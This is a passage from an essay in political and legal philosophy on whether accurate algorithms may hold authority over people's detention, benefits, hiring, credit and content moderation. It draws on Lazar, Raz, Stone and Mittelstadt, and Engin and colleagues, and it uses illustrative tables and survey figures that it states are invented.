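Other writers want to improve how judges use the tools. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that people debating whether risk tools are valid have neglected how judges use them. It cites Harris County, Texas, where a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the cash-bail system violated due process because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. A judge's unguided discretion can therefore be as unsafe as a bad algorithm. The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study show that good review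 is possible. An agency could study what they do and train the others, or give the hardest cases to reviewers who do well on seeded files.

Green doubts that better training and design would be enough. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case that let judges consider a risk score so long as it did not determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, but if it does, it has affected the result despite the judge's discretion. This is a good criticism of the court's reasoning, but it applies less to a reviewer who gathers information the software did not have, such as an officer who telephones the man's sister.

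Green thinks some uses of algorithms should be illegal however good the oversight is. In 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked the EU to set limits on several uses, including predictive policing, border control and risk assessment in criminal justice. Better review would not address the objection to some of these uses. Someone who objects to the police scanning every face in a crowd will not be reassured that two officers check each match. The case for banning bail scores is weaker, because a ban leaves the decision with judges who may be harsher or less consistent, and would also stop the police from using a score to release people sooner.

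Between these positions, Green would let an agency combine an algorithm with human judgment only if it had evidence that the combination worked. For deprivations, the agency should bear this burden, because the police can test the combination and a detained person cannot. Green's requirement of public approval is less reassuring. Few voters expect to be detained, and the judges who faced election became stricter, so a council might approve a tool that detained too many people. A popular vote should therefore not be able to waive the requirement for evidence about errors.

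An agency that fails the test should stop using the score to detain people or cut off their income, though it could keep using it to release people or approve payments. It should not be free to remove the reviewer and let the software act alone. A benefits office could find out in a few weeks whether it passes by giving its caseworkers invented files with known mistakes, before the software stops anyone's payments.

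## What these cases show about the authority of algorithms

Suppose the software at the police station passed every possible audit and detained only people who would have missed court. A human reviewer could not then reduce its mistakes, and the police could save money by not employing one. It would still be unclear whether the software had authority over the people it detained, meaning the right to decide what happened to them, because philosophers disagree about where authority comes from.

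### What, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what those who hold power over others use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. The "how" question is about legitimacy. Power is legitimate when its holders stay within set limits, apply public rules consistently, let people contest the evidence against them, and can lose their positions if they break the rules. The "who" question is about authority, which Lazar thinks must come from the community subject to the power, usually through democratic procedures.

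Using power well does not settle who has the right to use it. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions about what people may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar concludes that it has no authority to govern, since it exists only because the company chose to create it.

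Lazar also requires publicity, which means that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether power is legitimate and who authorised it. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people it has chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that he didn't drop. The passer-by cannot tell whether she is a constable, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority.

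The software at the police station could meet many of these demands. The police could publish the threshold and the facts that count towards a score, and let the man challenge his score immediately. They could check that two people with the same record get the same result, and that nobody's score changes because a clerk has misspelled a street name. Authorisation is harder if the police buy the software from a company. Suppose the company's engineers decide that arriving an hour late counts as missing court. Voters elected the legislature that let the police detain likely absconders, but nobody authorised the engineers to define absconding. Lazar similarly worries that the head of the company that made COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by choosing which definition of fairness its engineers use.

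The legislature could solve this problem by writing the definition and the threshold itself, without requiring a human to decide each case. Lazar accepts that officials can sometimes satisfy the publicity requirement by explaining the system as a whole instead of each decision. So although accuracy doesn't give anyone authority on his account, the account doesn't rule out solely automated detention. The authority would belong to the legislature and the officials who used the software, much as it does when officials use a printed form.

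A more capable system would be less like a form, because it could make decisions that its designers and operators cannot foresee or control. Lazar argues that such a system itself exercises power. His example is a language model trained to apply a list of loosely worded and sometimes conflicting principles. If a legislature instructed such a model to detain people "where the public interest requires it", the model's decisions would settle most of what the law meant, and voters would have authorised little more than the model's use.

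### Can Raz's test justify a cell?

An older theory seems more favorable to the authority of accurate machines. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) returned to what he called the service conception. He asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's, and answered that authority normally helps people act on reasons they already have. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, illustrate this with a guide on a wildlife tour. The tourists want photographs but also want to stay alive, and the guide knows better than they do when to leave the animals. They do better by following her instructions than by judging the danger themselves.

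Making better decisions than someone does not always justify having authority over them. *The Service Conception*, an article on Raz's theory, describes a further "independence condition", under which authority is justified only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. A well-informed aunt might pick a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but most people think the niece should choose.

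The man at the police station has good reasons to attend court, since he is legally required to go and will be in more trouble if he doesn't. If he tends to forget dates, he might do better by following software that tells him when to leave home and which bus to catch. Such software would have much the same authority over him as the guide has over the tourists.

Detention is different because it doesn't require the detainee to follow an order. The software sends its order to a custody officer, who locks the door whether or not the detainee agrees. His agreement is equally unnecessary when he is taken to court on Monday.

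Raz's test applies better to the officer. She has reasons to detain people who would abscond and to release everyone else. If the software predicts who will abscond more accurately than she does, she may act better on those reasons by following it. The software might then have authority over her, but this would not give either of them authority over the man. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation even if a junior doctor is right to defer to a diagnostic program.

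A defender of automated detention could reply that the man has wider reasons, such as supporting courts that protect him too, and that he might serve these better by accepting the software's order than by trusting his own promise to turn up. This is plausible if he really would have missed court. But 72 per cent of the people flagged by the imperfect tool described earlier would have appeared anyway, and a weekend in a cell didn't help them do so. Even if a perfect tool spared these people, Raz's test would show at most that the man ought to walk into the cell. The defender would need another argument to show that an officer may push him in if he refuses.

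Lazar makes a related criticism of theories of authority, including Raz's, that focus on law and obedience. He imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes forbidden acts impossible. Its residents cannot steal or assault anyone, so they never have to decide whether to obey. But it still matters who gave the designers the right to choose what the residents can do. The same question arises about a locked cell, which holds a prisoner whether or not the prisoner obeys.

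Stopping a welfare payment fails Raz's test more plainly, because it usually serves the taxpayer and not the person who loses the money. Forced medication comes closest to passing, because a doctor or a program may be better than a patient at choosing the drug that would give her back the life she wants. But there is a strong case that she should decide for herself what enters her body, even if she decides badly, so forced medication would often fail the independence condition.

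Accurate predictions also don't settle whether a missed hearing is bad enough to justify a weekend in a cell. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that reasonable people will disagree about how to weigh wrongful imprisonment against the safety of the community. Somebody has to choose, and predicting well doesn't entitle anyone to choose for everybody else. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues more generally that Raz's test does not explain when a democratic government's authority is legitimate.

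Rubel and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. In their view, a policy needs less democratic support as the evidence that it is a good policy gets stronger, provided that people believe in it because of that evidence. This is a sensible compromise, but evidence about policing software is seldom strong enough to reduce the need for democratic support by much. In July 2011, while police in Santa Cruz, California, were trying PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, burglaries there were 27 per cent lower than a year earlier. But a fall in one type of crime in one city could have many causes, and a RAND Corporation study of a similar system found no statistically significant effect on crime.

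### Detention as a test case

Liberty, movement, bodily integrity and basic income are a good test of whether accuracy is enough to give an algorithm authority. If no algorithm may take them away, however accurate it is, then accuracy is not enough. If an algorithm may, then people who want human decision-makers in general lose their best example, and they could hardly insist that a person decide whether to refuse a loan when software is allowed to imprison someone.

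Accuracy is not enough for authority, and this is easier to show than the test suggests. Without discussing detention, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a brilliant investor has no right to manage a spendthrift friend's money, even if she would manage it better and cares about his welfare. They also ask why Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions when Joe may not, even if Joe is wise, fair and accurate. Joe lacks authorisation, so being human is not enough for authority either.

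A more demanding test is a case in which only the human decision is missing. Suppose the legislature has approved the software's rules and threshold, anyone can read them, the software makes no mistakes that a judge would have avoided, and the man can have his case checked again within minutes. If the software still may not detain him, a human decision must matter for some reason other than accuracy, authorisation or the chance to correct mistakes. The arguments from accountability and dignity are attempts to identify that reason.

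Someone could consistently let software detain defendants who are likely to abscond and still reserve other decisions for people. A detained person can lose a great deal, but predicting whether someone will come to court is not an especially human task. Choosing a foster family for a child calls for more judgment. So does deciding whether a prisoner's remorse is sincere, although less may depend on it.

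Using an algorithm to confine someone could also be justified even if the algorithm had no authority to do so. Lazar accepts, as do Stone and Mittelstadt, that a sufficiently important purpose can justify using power that nobody properly authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but it was still better that somebody enforced that law. Similarly, it might be justifiable for software to seal a laboratory during a leak of a deadly virus, even if that trapped a technician for an hour. Someone could approve of that and still object to software that ran the bail system.

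### Changing one thing at a time

People may recoil from automated detention because the state is locking up a man no court has convicted, or because they expect the software to be wrong, rather than because no human made the decision. Changing one feature of the case at a time can help separate these reasons.

| Change to the Friday-night case | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An officer detains exactly the same people | If this seems just as bad, the software is not the main problem |
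| The software stops making mistakes | If the objection disappears, it was about error |
| A statute requires detention for anyone with the man's record | If this seems just as bad when a clerk applies it, the objection is to the rule |
| The software only releases people | If nobody minds, the lack of a human is not objectionable by itself |

In one comparison, two detainees had identical records, but a judge held one and a program held the other. When the decision was correct and the reasons were genuine, having a program decide instead of a judge caused a real but modest loss.

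Medical implants suggest that consent matters more than whether a human approves each action. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it a painful shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous, and hardly anyone thinks a doctor should approve each shock. If a court ordered a violent offender to carry an equally reliable implant that sedated him whenever it detected rage, many people who accept the defibrillator would be horrified. Requiring a nurse to approve each dose would not reassure them much.

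The implants also differ in whom they serve, which matters to Lazar's account of why medicine is special. Critics of his publicity requirement say that a sensible patient would choose a mysterious treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that in medicine, trials can show whether the treatment works, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and the doctor wants the patient to get better.

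Detention has these advantages to a much smaller degree. The police cannot see what the people they detained would have done, although releasing some of them at random would help them find out. A good record might earn the police some trust. But no improvement in the software would remove the conflict of interest between the man, who wants to go home, and the police, who want to be sure of finding him on Monday. This conflict is a good reason for detention to have more safeguards than medicine. It doesn't show that one of them must be a human decision, because a human officer would have the same conflict with him.

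Some features of these cases cannot be changed separately. Detention without coercion is impossible, for example, because a man who can leave the cell whenever he likes is not detained. It is also difficult to imagine software that never makes mistakes, and someone told to assume it may still be thinking of Robodebt.

A survey could reduce this problem by giving each participant only one version of the case. These invented figures show the percentage of participants who object to each version.

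| | Officer decides | Software decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many mistaken detentions | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| No mistaken detentions | 20 | 30 | 10 |

When there are many mistakes, the share of people who object to the software is 30 percentage points higher than the share who object to the officer. Without mistakes, the difference is 10 points. On these figures, about two-thirds of the extra hostility to software would come from how people react to its mistakes, and at most a third from the absence of a human. The real proportions could be quite different. The offenders who told Mandeep Dhami that they preferred a human judge were evidently worried about more than mistakes.

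Such a survey would help explain people's intuitions, but it could not show that those intuitions were right. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against confusing what the public accepts with what is legitimate, and point out that Enron had an excellent reputation before its misconduct came to light. People may also get used to software that has been part of daily life for years and stop asking who authorised it.

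The case of detention is strong evidence that accuracy doesn't give an algorithm authority. It is weaker evidence that a human must decide every case, because much of what seems wrong with automated detention would be just as wrong if an officer made the decision.

### Hiring, credit and content moderation

Someone who thinks that detention requires a human decision has to work out what smaller losses require. On a threshold view, a human must decide a case only if it is serious enough. Engin and colleagues take this view of government decisions. They place a decision in the non-delegable core if it meets any one of their criteria, and they say the core does not apply to decisions that meet none.

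On a graded view, decisions with higher stakes require more human involvement. A parking fine might need no human approval, a small grant might need a person to hear appeals, ending a benefit might need an official's approval, and detention might need an independent judge's approval. This fits the opinion, shared by Lazar and by Rubel and colleagues, that legitimacy comes in degrees.

| | Threshold view | Graded view |
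|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Software may reject applicants | Software may screen applicants, but a person checks disputed rejections and makes the final choice |
| Credit | Software may refuse loans | Software may refuse a store card, but a person reviews the refusal of a loan that would save someone's home |
| Content moderation | Software may remove posts | Software may remove posts, but a person hears appeals and approves the closure of an account that someone lives on |

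A threshold is easy to check, but it encourages agencies to stay just below it, as with the curfew that grew by two hours at a time. The graded view handles this better, because each added hour strengthens the man's claim to a human decision. But it also lets agencies argue for weaker review. The police might say that one weekend is only moderately serious and so needs only a moderately careful review, which could soon amount to no more than a signature. The best version of the graded view therefore sets a fixed minimum of human review for the gravest losses, which the agency cannot reduce.

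Employers and lenders may not need a new justification for much of what they automate. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that the law already gives companies the power to hire and fire, and that people who set loan terms or screen applicants may be using power that is already legitimate. A bank that once added up applicants' points on paper doesn't gain a new power over its customers when a computer does the same sum. It may gain one if the software lets it make different kinds of decisions, or lets an outside company decide which applicants count as risky.

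Consent can also justify some of these systems, but only if a person knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. Someone who dislikes a shop's credit check can usually do without its store card, but someone applying for the only job in town has less choice. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people who are already poor or excluded tend to have the fewest alternatives, and conclude that consent is suitable at best for low-stakes systems.

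Rejection for a job or loan matters more when the applicant has nowhere else to apply, which favours treating the need for human involvement in hiring and credit as a matter of degree. An employer could hardly vary its procedure according to how desperate each applicant was, but a regulator could require more human involvement where one program screens applicants for most of the jobs in an industry.

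Content moderation is harder to classify under either view. Removing a single post is usually a small matter, and platforms handle far too many for a person to approve each removal. But sometimes platforms enforce the law for the state. Lazar describes how governments have passed the enforcement of copyright to online platforms, which avoid liability for pirated material if they take it down promptly. The platforms have a reason to remove too much, since they risk a lawsuit if they leave up a pirated film but very little if they take down a lawful parody. In Lazar's view, they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. A person who reviewed one deleted parody could restore it, but would not notice from that case alone that the platforms had changed how the law applies.

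### The combined effect of small decisions

That is a reason to worry about using detention as the test case. If people look for the wrongs of automation only in grave decisions about one person, they may overlook the combined effect of many small ones. Lazar argues more generally that when a few people control a system that affects millions, they can have a great deal of power even if the system changes each person's life only slightly.

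Hiring illustrates how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects half of them at the screening stage. If the employers use unrelated methods, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is

0.5^10 = 1/1,024,

so about one of the 1,000 will get no interviews. If all ten employers buy the same software and it gives each applicant the same score everywhere, 500 people will get none.

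| | Ten unrelated methods | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejections | About 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People whom every employer rejects | About 1 | 500 |

The number of rejections is about the same, and no single rejection looks worse than before. A manager who reviewed every rejection at her own company might find nothing unusual. Someone would have to compare all ten employers to see the problem. Human approval of each decision would help only if the managers judged independently enough to disagree with the score and with one another.

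Policing software can also make a small difference grow. Engin and colleagues mention programs that keep updating themselves on their own results. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police record slightly more in one of them. The program sends extra patrols there, the patrols record more offences, and the program responds by sending still more patrols. Each decision about where to send a car is trivial, and no resident could appeal against it. After a few years, people in that district may be much more likely than those in the other to have a criminal record, and therefore a high score at the police station.

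Engin and colleagues respond by extending the non-delegable core from single decisions to patterns of decisions. For patterns, they want an institution that watches the effect on the whole population and can correct it, rather than a human in each decision. Their main example is content moderation. One deleted post does little harm, but millions of deletions and rankings can narrow what the public is able to discuss.

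For small decisions, monitoring overall results is a better remedy than involving a person in every decision, which would be extremely expensive and would often miss the pattern. Monitoring would also help with detention. The New York office's overall figures showed that officials had almost stopped releasing immigrants, which could not be seen in individual files. Grave decisions need both monitoring and human attention to each case, since a monitor may not discover the pattern for a year.

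A monitor would also have considerable power. A government office that could tell a platform to show fewer posts of one kind might protect public debate or censor it. Citizens would need to know who had authorised the office and what it was doing, just as they would with the platform.
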